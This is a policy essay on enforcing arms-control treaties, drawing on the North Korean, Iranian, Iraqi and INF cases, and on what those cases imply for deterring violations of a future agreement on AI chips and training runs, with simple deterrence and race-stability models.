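The IAEA began inspecting North Korea's nuclear sites in 1992. North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and in March announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

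In May the council called on North Korea to cooperate but did not impose sanctions, which China opposed. The United States sought a deal instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, later said the prospect of sanctions had been instrumental in persuading North Korea. The threat of a penalty may therefore have had some effect even though no one carried it out.

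The freeze held for about eight years, but North Korea also began a secret programme to enrich uranium, which the United States discovered in 2002. The bargain collapsed, and in January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the NPT, this time permanently. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme on 14 October 2006, five days after its first nuclear test. Inspectors had found the original discrepancy within months, but the penalty came only after North Korea had acquired the nuclear weapons the treaty was meant to deny it.

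In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, rather than international inspectors, revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water facility at Arak. IAEA inspectors visited Natanz the following February, and in November 2003 the agency's director general reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years and repeatedly breached its obligations.

The board strongly deplored this but avoided a formal finding of non-compliance, which would have sent the matter to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and wanted to negotiate a permanent arrangement. This was the first motive Iklé had described, that another policy looked more promising than punishment. The choice was not unreasonable, since Iran suspended enrichment for much of the next two years.

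In August 2005 Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas used for enrichment. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency formally found Iran in noncompliance on 24 September and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The council demanded in July that Iran suspend enrichment and imposed its first sanctions on 23 December. Iran kept enriching uranium and accepted strict long-term limits only in 2015, after several more rounds of sanctions and in return for sanctions relief.

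### Russia's cruise missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Its inspections ended in 2001 because the negotiators had assumed that ten years of checks after the last missiles were destroyed would be enough. When Russia developed a cruise missile that violated the ban, American intelligence had to discover it without inspectors.

The Obama administration raised the matter privately in May 2013 and published its finding in July 2014. Koch and colleagues note that by 2015 officials were considering economic measures and a broad range of military responses, but took no action, at least in public. Russia would not admit that the missile existed. The United States did not publicly give the missile's Russian designation until late 2017, so outside experts could do little to check the accusation.

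In December 2017 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in making the missile. The restrictions were unlikely to do much harm to a state-backed arms programme. The United States suspended its obligations under the treaty in February 2019 and withdrew in August.

By then Russia had deployed the missile, while the United States was only starting to develop new ones. Withdrawal allowed the United States to catch up, but Russia kept its lead and was no longer bound by the treaty. Iklé had expected this outcome from a purely restorative response.

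### Iraq, where the penalty came first

The UN imposed comprehensive sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after it invaded Kuwait. The ceasefire resolution of April 1991 kept them in place until Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Because the sanctions would end only once Iraq had satisfied the inspectors, the inspectors did not have to persuade anyone to start punishing Iraq.

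On 18 April 1991 Iraq declared some chemical weapons and missiles, but denied having any biological weapons or a nuclear weapons programme. By the end of June inspectors had found evidence of secret uranium enrichment, and on 18 July the IAEA's board found Iraq in non-compliance. The UN's special commission later destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and supervised the destruction of almost 700 tons of chemical agent. In *Verification, Compliance, and Enforcement*, Lewis concludes that verification has worked better than enforcement, with Iraq in 1991 as the notable exception.

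However, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991, with no inspectors present and few records. It also hid its biological weapons programme, and admitted its full extent only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. Iraq had lied so often that inspectors had little reason to believe it when it said the remaining weapons were gone. A government that claimed its missing AI chips had burned in a fire would be just as hard to believe.

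Support for the sanctions also weakened. They impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and Russia and France wanted to resume trade. American officials hinted that sanctions would remain while Saddam stayed in power, even if inspectors found no banned weapons, which gave him less reason to cooperate. On 16 December 1998, after the head of the special commission reported that Iraq was again obstructing its work, the United States and Britain began 70 hours of bombing. The inspectors had left just before, and Iraq did not let them back for almost four years. Koch and colleagues judge the bombing counterproductive.

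Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under the threat of invasion. They found no nuclear weapons programme, but could not account for some chemical and biological material. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Force had helped to disarm Iraq in the early 1990s. But its later use interrupted the monitoring that could have shown Iraq had disarmed, and then led to a war over weapons that no longer existed.

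### The Iran deal's snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran knew that Russia or China could veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so they created a procedure, known as the snapback, that a veto could not block. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, adopted in July 2015, a state taking part in the deal could notify the council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The council then had 30 days to pass a resolution *continuing* the relief from sanctions. If it did not, the old UN sanctions automatically returned, so a permanent member could restore them by vetoing the resolution. The snapback procedure would expire on 18 October 2025.

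In August 2020, the United States became the first country to try to trigger the automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran. President Trump had left the nuclear deal in 2018, but his administration argued that the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the council's fifteen members disagreed, and most governments ignored the move. Although the sanctions were designed to return automatically, their return still depended on governments agreeing that a country had validly triggered it.

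Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019, a year after the American withdrawal. Britain, France and Germany protested but did not trigger the snapback because they hoped to rescue the deal. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The deal allowed no more than 3.67%, and weapons typically use about 90%. The three governments triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. The sanctions returned on 28 September (27 September in New York), although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

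The automatic part of the snapback procedure took 30 days, but the decision to start it had taken more than six years. As with an expiring chip licence, the penalty takes effect if nobody acts. But a licence starts to run out as soon as it is issued, while the snapback's 30 days began only when a government chose to start them.

Military action had already overtaken diplomacy. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, for the first time in almost 20 years. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. The Security Council had authorised neither attack. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer check what had happened to the highly enriched uranium. As in Iraq in 1998, bombing damaged the violator's facilities but also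 left the outside world knowing much less about them. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

Lewis had argued years earlier that automatic enforcement or a fixed scale of reprisals would not work in practice, because politics and the circumstances of each case would always prevail. The snapback is a partial counterexample because it overcame the veto, but politics still determined when it began and who would obey it.

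### What decided the response

How governments respond to a violation seems to depend more on its size than on the wording of the treaty. They tend to follow the treaty's procedures when a violation is large, but they usually handle a small one through quiet consultation, even if the text calls for something tougher. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and, in the 1980s, separated some plutonium. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council. South Korea had cooperated with the inspectors, and the quantities were far too small for a weapon.

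The response also depends on who the violator is. Permanent members of the UN Security Council and their close allies have been practically immune from UN penalties. South Korea is an American ally. The United States and Russia missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons, and the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention let them continue under supervision. After Syria used chemical weapons, Russia vetoed Security Council action and in 2017 ended the joint UN investigation that had been assigning blame.

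Carnegie Endowment's *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (2010) similarly concludes that, under a future ban on nuclear weapons, smaller states would hesitate to impose sanctions on a great power, let alone attack it. An agreement on AI chips would have this problem from the start, because the two states it would most need to bind, the United States and China, both have a veto in the UN Security Council. To enforce the agreement, each would have to rely mainly on what it could do directly to the other.

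For such responses, Koch and colleagues put the most weight on how much each side cares. In three of their four cases, the violator had more at stake in cheating than the enforcers had in stopping it. Germany wanted to rebuild its army in the 1920s and 1930s more than Britain and France wanted to prevent it, and when Hitler openly rejected the limits in 1935, the two governments only protested. At Krasnoyarsk the stakes were more even, and the Americans held out longer.

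Koch and colleagues also think that agreements between two states are easier to enforce, because one government can hold its position without keeping a coalition together. America's allies doubted that the radar was very serious, and might have settled for less if they had been parties to the treaty. This advantage has limits, though, since Russia kept its missile in the INF Treaty dispute, which was also essentially between Washington and Moscow.

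A handful of cases cannot show how much each factor matters, because the factors often occur together. North Korea had a lot at stake, a powerful neighbour that opposed sanctions, and artillery within range of Seoul. Any of these might explain why other states hesitated.

### The violations that never happened

The famous cases are also a biased sample. A government that considers cheating but decides the risk is too great leaves no violation for historians to study. Small breaches that officials correct after a telephone call seldom become famous either. Some detected violations stay secret because exposing them may reveal the accusing government's sources or convince other members that they need to cheat too.

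Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they chose only cases of non-compliance, but reply that arms-control agreements nobody has violated are rare. But a treaty that fails to deter one violation can still deter many others. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026) argues that detection should count as a success for the NPT. This gives the inspectors fair credit for finding North Korea's discrepancy quickly, although detection did not keep North Korea from getting the bomb.

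The wider effects of that failure were smaller than many people feared. Roberts had predicted that if efforts to restore compliance succeeded in Iraq or North Korea but not both, the treaty system would weaken but not collapse. By the time North Korea carried out its sixth nuclear test in September 2017, no other state had followed it out of the NPT.

A record of treaty violations and penalties doesn't show how many governments monitoring deterred. Suppose 100 governments consider violating a treaty, monitoring deters 90 of them, and eight of the ten that cheat escape any penalty for years. Historians would see ten violations and eight failures of enforcement. They would see the same record if only ten governments had ever been tempted and monitoring had deterred none of them.

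## How much does reporting alone deter?

Because the historical record leaves out violations that never happened, estimates of deterrence have to start from the choice facing a would-be violator. A company tempted to divert chips, or a government tempted to start a forbidden training run, can compare what it would gain with what it should expect to lose. If nothing else matters to it, reporting deters it when:

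*G* < *p* × *r* × *L*

The violator gains *G* from the violation and would lose *L* from a response. The chance of detection is *p*, and the chance of a response after detection is *r*. The violator usually keeps *G* even if caught, because a reporting-only chip goes on computing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gain from cheating is 1, the loss from a response is 5, the chance of detection is 90% and the chance that detection leads to a response is 20%. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.9, which is less than the gain, so cheating is worthwhile. Perfect detection would raise the expected loss only to 1, equal to the gain. Raising the chance of a response to 50%, with detection still at 90%, would raise the expected loss to 2.25, more than twice the gain. Better sensors therefore add very little deterrence when monitoring is already good and governments rarely act on it.

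Small differences in the chance of a response can also change the result. In this example, cheating is worthwhile if that chance is 20% but not if it is 23%, and nobody can estimate a government's resolve that precisely. CSET's Feldgoise had good reason to call the deterrent effect of chip tracking unknowable.

The condition also covers Iklé's case, where the response only restores the old situation. *L* then equals *G*, so any doubt about detection or response makes cheating worthwhile.

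Deterrence depends on the violator's beliefs about these values. According to most accounts by former Soviet officials, Moscow underestimated the American response to the Krasnoyarsk radar, and a correct estimate might have stopped it from building the radar there.

### Does evidence that others can check make a response more likely?

Signed chip reports are designed to improve detection, but they might also make governments more willing to respond. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal intelligence about other countries' violations but hold back because they fear exposing how they got it. The two researchers think international organisations can help if they are equipped to analyse secret material and act on it. Signed chip reports mostly avoid the risk of exposing sources, because all the parties already know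 how the chips produce them and anyone with the public key can check them.

Evidence that outsiders could check might have helped in the dispute over Russia's cruise missile, when outside experts could do little to verify the American accusation for more than four years. If a chip in Malaysia signed a usage log showing a forbidden training run, allies would not have to take Washington's word for it, and governments that found it convenient to dispute the evidence would need another reason to do so.

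Signed evidence can remove doubt about a violation, but governments that are reluctant to respond could often still find a reason not to. The IAEA's board, for example, put off a formal finding against Iran in 2003. A careful violator would disconnect the chip or use hidden capacity, leaving no signed evidence at all. Signed evidence should therefore help most against careless violators, or when a company's account of its chips conflicts with the chips' records.

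Sharing evidence widely can even weaken an agreement. In an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson describe two ways this happens. A government that learns many others are cheating may conclude that cheating will do little damage to its own reputation. Or it may see a particular violation as a threat and break the rules to protect itself.

In one model, a powerful state alone knows about a violation and must decide whether to reveal it. If it can punish the violator severely enough to reverse the violation, it gains by telling everyone. If it cannot, it may do better to keep quiet so that other states do not cheat too. Declassified documents on nuclear proliferation fit this pattern. American leaders shared evidence when they hoped to organise punishment, but obscured violations they thought were irreversible and likely to encourage other states to cheat.

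If chips sent the same reports to every member of a treaty, nobody could keep a violation secret. A response would then be more likely if some member could reverse the violation. If none could, every government would learn at the same time that a rival was pulling ahead and that no one could stop it. Sending reports first to a confidential commission, like those in the US-Soviet treaties, would preserve some discretion but also make it easier to do nothing.

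### Smugglers, importing states and states that make their own chips

Detection is usually the weak point in deterring a smuggling company. If 90% of smuggling goes unnoticed, which is the higher of Feldgoise's two illustrative percentages, then *p* is about 0.1. If the authorities also respond to only half of the cases they detect, the loss has to be more than 20 times the gain to deter a smuggler. If chip reports raised the chance of detection to 80%, the loss would have to be more than 2.5 times the gain.

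American law can impose losses of that size on an established business. A distributor might stand to make $5 million from a diversion but lose a business worth $20 million if the authorities acted. Its expected loss would be $1 million at the lower detection rate and $8 million at the higher one. A shell company set up for a single deal has almost nothing to lose unless prosecutors can reach its owners. Tracking may therefore drive established firms out of smuggling and leave it to shell companies, so exporters would still need to check who their customers are.

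At present, many traders evidently expect the gains to outweigh the risks. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, describes the trade as lucrative and apparently growing, with many people willing to break the rules for profit.

Location reports also leave *p* close to zero for violations that do not involve moving a chip. Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the apparent gap in its chip count, rents computing power to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting chips to China. A timing check could help catch diversion, but a rented chip would pass it. The Commerce Department's November rule tries to address rentals. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba now have to identify their end users (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect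 access to American AI*).

A state that depends on imported chips has more to lose than a shell company, because the seller can refuse to supply it again. Nuclear energy offers a parallel. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that states with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programmes attract monitoring that can reveal weapons work, and they make the state more vulnerable to sanctions. A country that builds its AI industry on foreign chips may likewise give the supplier information and leverage.

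The leverage works more slowly with chips, though. A reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, while a reporting-only chip needs nothing more from its seller. A country that normally replaces a fifth of its chips each year would lose about 20% of its existing computing power in the first year of a complete cut-off, and would have lost about 40% by the end of the second. It would also fall behind countries buying newer, faster chips, but a government that expects to finish a forbidden project within months might accept that.

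A state that makes its own chips is the hardest to deter. Its rivals cannot cut off its supply, so they would have to threaten wider trade sanctions, military competition or the end of an agreement it values. It also controls the factories, which makes undeclared chips easier to hide. Its rivals may also hesitate to punish a country powerful enough to retaliate.

### What sanctions can deter

General studies of sanctions give little reason to expect *L* to be large or reliable. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott rated about a third of the cases in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990) as successes. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed those 40 successes for *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five. Chayes adds that even universal sanctions tend to leak, as they did in Iraq, and are hard to sustain.

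Like the record of treaty violations, these counts miss countries that behaved well because they could foresee the penalty. They include only sanctions that a government openly threatened or imposed. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this omission hides most of the benefit of sanctions. In the late 1970s the United States passed laws that made sanctions against countries seeking nuclear weapons more credible, and began to use them regularly. He finds that sanctions since then have failed to stop weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other countries from starting one.

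The deterrence condition explains this. A country that depends heavily on American trade or military protection has a large *L* and is likely to give up the idea of nuclear weapons early. The countries that go ahead are mostly insulated regimes with little to lose, so the sanctions Washington then imposes have little effect. Miller supports the argument with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan, whose nuclear weapons programmes both ended under American pressure. Julia MacDonald, who reviewed his later book in a roundtable published by the online forum ISSF, found his evidence on sanctions convincing.

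If chips follow the same pattern, potential cheaters have to know about the penalties and believe in them before they start to cheat. Penalties would also be most likely to work on countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, which want American chips and good relations with Washington. Miller's results are less encouraging for a treaty with China, which does not rely on American protection.

Threats also fail if the target expects to suffer whatever it does. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that a government has to believe it can avoid sanctions by complying. Libya gave up its banned weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its leader. In 2018 Washington restored sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal.

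The condition can include this. If *q* is the chance that a country suffers the same loss even when it complies, punishment deters only when:

*G* < (*p* × *r* − *q*) × *L*

In the earlier example, a 90% chance of detection and a 50% chance of a response produced an expected loss of 2.25. If the country thinks it has a 30% chance of losing its supply even if it obeys every rule, cheating adds only (0.45 − 0.3) × 5 = 0.75 to its expected loss. This is less than the gain of 1, so cheating is again the better choice.

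Chip buyers have some reason to worry about this. Chatham House recounts that the Trump administration scrapped its predecessor's main rule on AI chip exports in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on some advanced chips while imposing a 25% tariff on them, and that Congress meanwhile pushed for tighter controls. A data centre that reports faithfully could still lose its chip supply if Washington changed its policy. Deterrence would therefore also be stronger if honest buyers had assurances, such as the looser export rules that the Chip Security Act's June text allows the Commerce Department to recommend.

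### How much China still depends on foreign chips

China used to depend on Nvidia almost completely. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, said the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In the first half of 2026 its share was 34%, according to figures from the market-research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

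| Supplier | Share of data-centre AI chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia (US) | 34% (678,000 chips) |
| Huawei | 28% (572,000 chips) |
| T-Head, owned by Alibaba | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |

Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000. The five Chinese companies in the table together had 47% of the market, and there were other Chinese suppliers too.

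These figures may make China look more self-sufficient than it is, because they count chips rather than computing power and leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. A treaty on powerful AI would mainly concern that kind of training, so a cut-off would still do some damage where it matters most.

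Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Halving a leading laboratory's pace would be a substantial loss. But the estimate comes from unnamed sources and concerns one company, and other Chinese companies may have better access to domestic chips.

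Carrying out the threat also weakens it, because each cut-off gives the target a stronger reason to build its own industry, and the next cut-off then does less damage. Controls initially held up sales of Nvidia's H200 in China, and by the time President Trump agreed to allow them, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips instead.

A Chatham House commentary goes further and argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because developers can make up for scarce hardware with more efficient methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. This is partly right, but the commentary accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, and competitors with more chips can use efficient methods too. The threat of cutting off chip supplies still has some force against China in 2026, but a treaty meant to last for decades could not rely on it.

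### A model of an agreement between two rivals

For two powers that can make their own chips, the biggest loss from cheating may be the end of the agreement itself. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to find when this loss would be enough to deter both sides from cheating. Each side can comply or secretly cheat. Once one discovers that the other is cheating, it abandons the agreement too, and both race to develop AI without restrictions.

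The value of an agreement that both sides keep is set at 1. Three other quantities then decide whether cheating pays:

- *U(W)* is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If it is 2, winning is twice as good as keeping the agreement.
- *P(doom)* is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides, for example through a major war, catastrophic misuse of AI or loss of control over it.
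- *P(W|D)* is the chance that the side that cheats first wins the race, if there is no catastrophe. It is close to 50% when the other side detects cheating quickly, and higher when the cheat can build up a lead first.

Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe. The agreement is stable when the expected value of cheating is less than the value of complying:

*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W|D)* < 1

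In Aarne and Petrie's main example, *U(W)* is 1.5 and *P(doom)* is 10%. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.9 gives 1.35, so *P(W|D)* has to be below 1 ÷ 1.35, or 0.74, to deter cheating. A state would need almost three-to-one odds of winning before cheating made sense. Aarne and Petrie think that chip reports could reveal cheating quickly enough to make such odds very unlikely.

The result depends heavily on the two assumed values:

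| Value of winning, *U(W)* | Chance of catastrophe, *P(doom)* | Stable if the first cheat's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 10% | 28% |

If winning is worth 2, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the first side to cheat has a 70% chance of winning, cheating is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26, which is more than 1, so the agreement fails. If winning is worth 4, the agreement fails even with instant detection, because an equal race is worth 4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.8 to each side.

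Aarne and Petrie set *U(W)* at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that is mostly content with what it has would put it close to 1, while one that values each additional share of the world's resources equally might put it between 2 and 10. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% because a race without any coordination should be more dangerous and the survey question did not cover lesser disasters such as a great-power war. But each country's leaders will decide based on their own beliefs, and a leader who is confident of controlling AI may think the risk is close to zero.

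The paper also gets one threshold wrong. It states that if *P(doom)* is above 1/*U(W)*, the agreement is stable whatever the first cheat's chance of winning. The correct threshold is 1 − 1/*U(W)*, which follows from setting *P(W|D)* to 1, its highest possible value. When winning is worth 1.5, the paper's formula gives 67% instead of 33%. When winning is worth 4, it gives 25% instead of 75%, which would make a very unstable agreement look safe. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 result, which comes from the correct inequality.

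The same calculation applies to deciding whether to join an agreement. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to have an 80% chance of winning the race. With the values in the main example, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than an equal agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing country could offer concessions to make up the difference.

The model also provides an unexpected argument for chips that only report. If one side breaks such an agreement, the other can respond at once because its own chips have no restrictions to remove, so cheating first brings only a small advantage. If the chips enforced the rules and one side secretly found a way round the restrictions, its rival would remain bound for longer, giving the cheat more time to build a lead. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on verification to be more stable in most cases, although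 the collapse of one could very quickly lead to a dangerous race.

### Where the model is too optimistic

The model assumes that the injured side always retaliates once it discovers cheating, which means *r* is 1 in the simpler condition. That assumption is more plausible for leaving an AI agreement than for imposing sanctions, because a government that leaves can resume work that many of its companies and officials want to do. But the United States took almost six years to suspend its obligations under the INF Treaty after it first raised Russia's missile with Moscow.

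A small change to the model shows how much the rival's response matters. The values stay the same as in the main example, except that, if there is no catastrophe, a cheat has a 60% chance of winning when its rival responds and is certain to win when its rival does not. If the rival always responds, cheating is worth 1.35 × 0.6 = 0.81 and the agreement holds. If the rival responds only half the time, the cheat's average chance of winning is 80%, cheating is worth 1.08 and the agreement fails. For the agreement to hold, the chance that the rival both detects the cheating and responds has to be at least 65%.

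Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat defeat as equal to catastrophe, since most governments would rather lose to a rival than see their country destroyed. If losing is worth half as much as the agreement, a government that cheats risks less, and the highest stable value of *P(W|D)* in the main example falls from 74% to 61%.

Choices in the model are also all-or-nothing, whereas real states can refuse one inspection, study ways to defeat the chips' security or run a small secret data centre. With the main example's values, an equal race is worth 0.675 to each side. If a small violation reduces the agreement's value to the injured side from 1 to 0.9, that side loses more by leaving than by tolerating the violation. A state that understands this can commit a series of small violations, none of which is worth ending the agreement over. The threat to withdraw therefore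 deters large violations much better than small ones, for which treaty members would need milder penalties.

At the other extreme, the model implies that if the risk of catastrophe is high enough, no state would cheat, even if it were certain to win. Aarne and Petrie call this conclusion obviously unrealistic, because a state with an overwhelming lead could slow down to reduce the danger. They think their general findings would hold in a more detailed model. That seems reasonable for the direction of each effect, but the 74% figure should not be taken as an estimate.

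### Do most states comply without being punished?

All these calculations assume that states look for profitable chances to cheat. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes thought this a poor description of how governments normally behave. In *On Compliance* (1993), they accept that nobody can measure how often states obey treaties in general, but argue that it is more useful to start by assuming that states tend to comply.

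They give practical reasons. Officials do not have time to recalculate the pros and cons of every obligation, so they follow the established rule unless something important changes. Once a treaty is in force, an official who wants to break it openly has to persuade colleagues whose routines are built around it. States also help write the treaties they sign, usually after long negotiations among their own ministries, so the terms reflect many of their interests.

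On this view, many violations are not deliberate. A treaty may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or economic and social changes may get in the way. Chayes and Chayes argue that consultation, technical help and openness are better remedies for such problems than sanctions, which they consider costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value. They also hold that likely discovery itself deters a state planning to cheat, because it reduces the benefit the state can expect.

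Reporting can lower *G*, the gain from a violation, as well as raise the expected loss, when the violation depends on secrecy. A government that hides a training run to surprise its rivals gains less if they learn about it in the first week and start preparing. But discovery doesn't make a finished model less capable or diverted chips slower, so in many cases discovery alone would reduce the gain only slightly.

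In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that states generally comply with treaties and that punishment is rare, but they reject the conclusion that punishment is therefore unimportant. They argue that states may comply because most of the treaties they sign require little of them.

They measure how demanding a treaty is by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. As the cuts become larger, the benefit of cheating grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37%, the largest possible in the model. The violator must lose at least as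 much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, regardless of how much it harmed the other side.

Several arms-control treaties fit the theory. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at roughly their existing number. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Neither agreement required much sacrifice, so the two sides had little reason to cheat. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required far more sacrifice, and Downs and colleagues describe widespread cheating in the years that followed. For example, a Japanese cruiser was 20% over its announced size, and two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

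The INF Treaty and the first START treaty, which cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40%, are harder to explain, because they made deep cuts without provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much that it may no longer have wanted the weapons it gave up. They may be right, but their reply makes the theory harder to test, because anyone could use the same argument to explain away almost any demanding treaty that states obeyed.

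Trade agreements give clearer support, because their enforcement rules became stricter over time. Under the older world trade system, a country accused of breaking the rules could block a ruling against it. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made rulings and permission to retaliate automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues doubt that states would have accepted the cuts without stronger enforcement.

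Both sides of this dispute could be right about different chip rules. A university in Germany that bought AI chips for its own research gains nothing by sending them to China. If its location reports stop, the likely cause is a fault, and a phone call will do more good than a penalty. A treaty that only required developers to declare large training runs they would have announced anyway would be almost as easy to comply with.

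A treaty that stopped the leading developers from training their next generation of models would require states to change their behavior more than almost any treaty they have signed. With the figures from the first example, reporting produces an expected loss of 0.9, which is enough to deter states that would gain 0.5 by breaking a rule but not states that would gain 1. If governments made the rule stricter without making a response more likely or more damaging, the chips could report just as accurately and no longer deter anyone.

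## How quickly would governments have to respond?

If deterrence fails, reporting can still keep a violator from getting what it wanted, but only if governments act before the violation is complete. Reporting therefore works as a safeguard only when:

response time < breakout time

Both periods start at the first forbidden step, so the wording of the rule affects how much warning governments get. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 operations and a state plans a run of 10^26. If the treaty has no other rule, nobody has grounds to object until the run is a tenth complete. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with two limits. It would ban runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22. A secret run would then break the agreement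 after 1% of the computing needed to reach the ban.

### From the first forbidden step to a countermeasure

Response time has six parts. The durations in the table are invented, but even the slow case is shorter than the time to the first penalty in every historical case except Iraq, where sanctions were already in force.

| Step | What has to happen | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting interval | The next report arrives, or fails to arrive | 1 hour | 1 day |
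| Detecting an anomaly | Software or an official notices something wrong | 1 hour | 3 days |
| Clarification | The owner gives an explanation and somebody checks it | 1 day | 14 days |
| Attribution | Officials work out who was responsible | 1 day | 30 days |
| Political decision | Governments judge whether it is a violation and choose a response | 2 days | 180 days |
| Taking effect | The measure begins to stop or offset the violation | 1 day | 30 days |
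| Total | | About 5 days | 258 days |

Better chips mainly shorten the first two steps, reporting and detection. In the slow case, making both instant would save only four of the 258 days. Governments could save more time by doing several things at once, such as drafting sanctions while they wait for the owner's explanation.

Nuclear inspectors use a method that could speed up clarification. At some fuel plants, operators send details of their work to a secure electronic mailbox almost as it happens, and IAEA inspectors arrive at random times and on short notice to check those details. The operator has to commit to an account before knowing whether anyone will check it. A data centre could report its workloads in the same way. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, so they could investigate an unusual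 report within hours.

Attribution is easy if the chips are in a government laboratory, but it takes longer if they belong to a company and the government says it knew nothing about the run.

### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The IAEA has used numerical goals for detecting the diversion of nuclear material since the late 1970s. They start from the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency then estimates the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal bomb parts.

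The conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*. The detection goals come from an earlier edition, as quoted in Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). *Characterization of Safeguards Implementation Schedules for Advanced Reactors* (Sabatino, Ball and colleagues, 2021) describes a schedule of monthly, quarterly, annual or random checks that is consistent with these goals.

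| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Their pure compounds, and unused fuel containing plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
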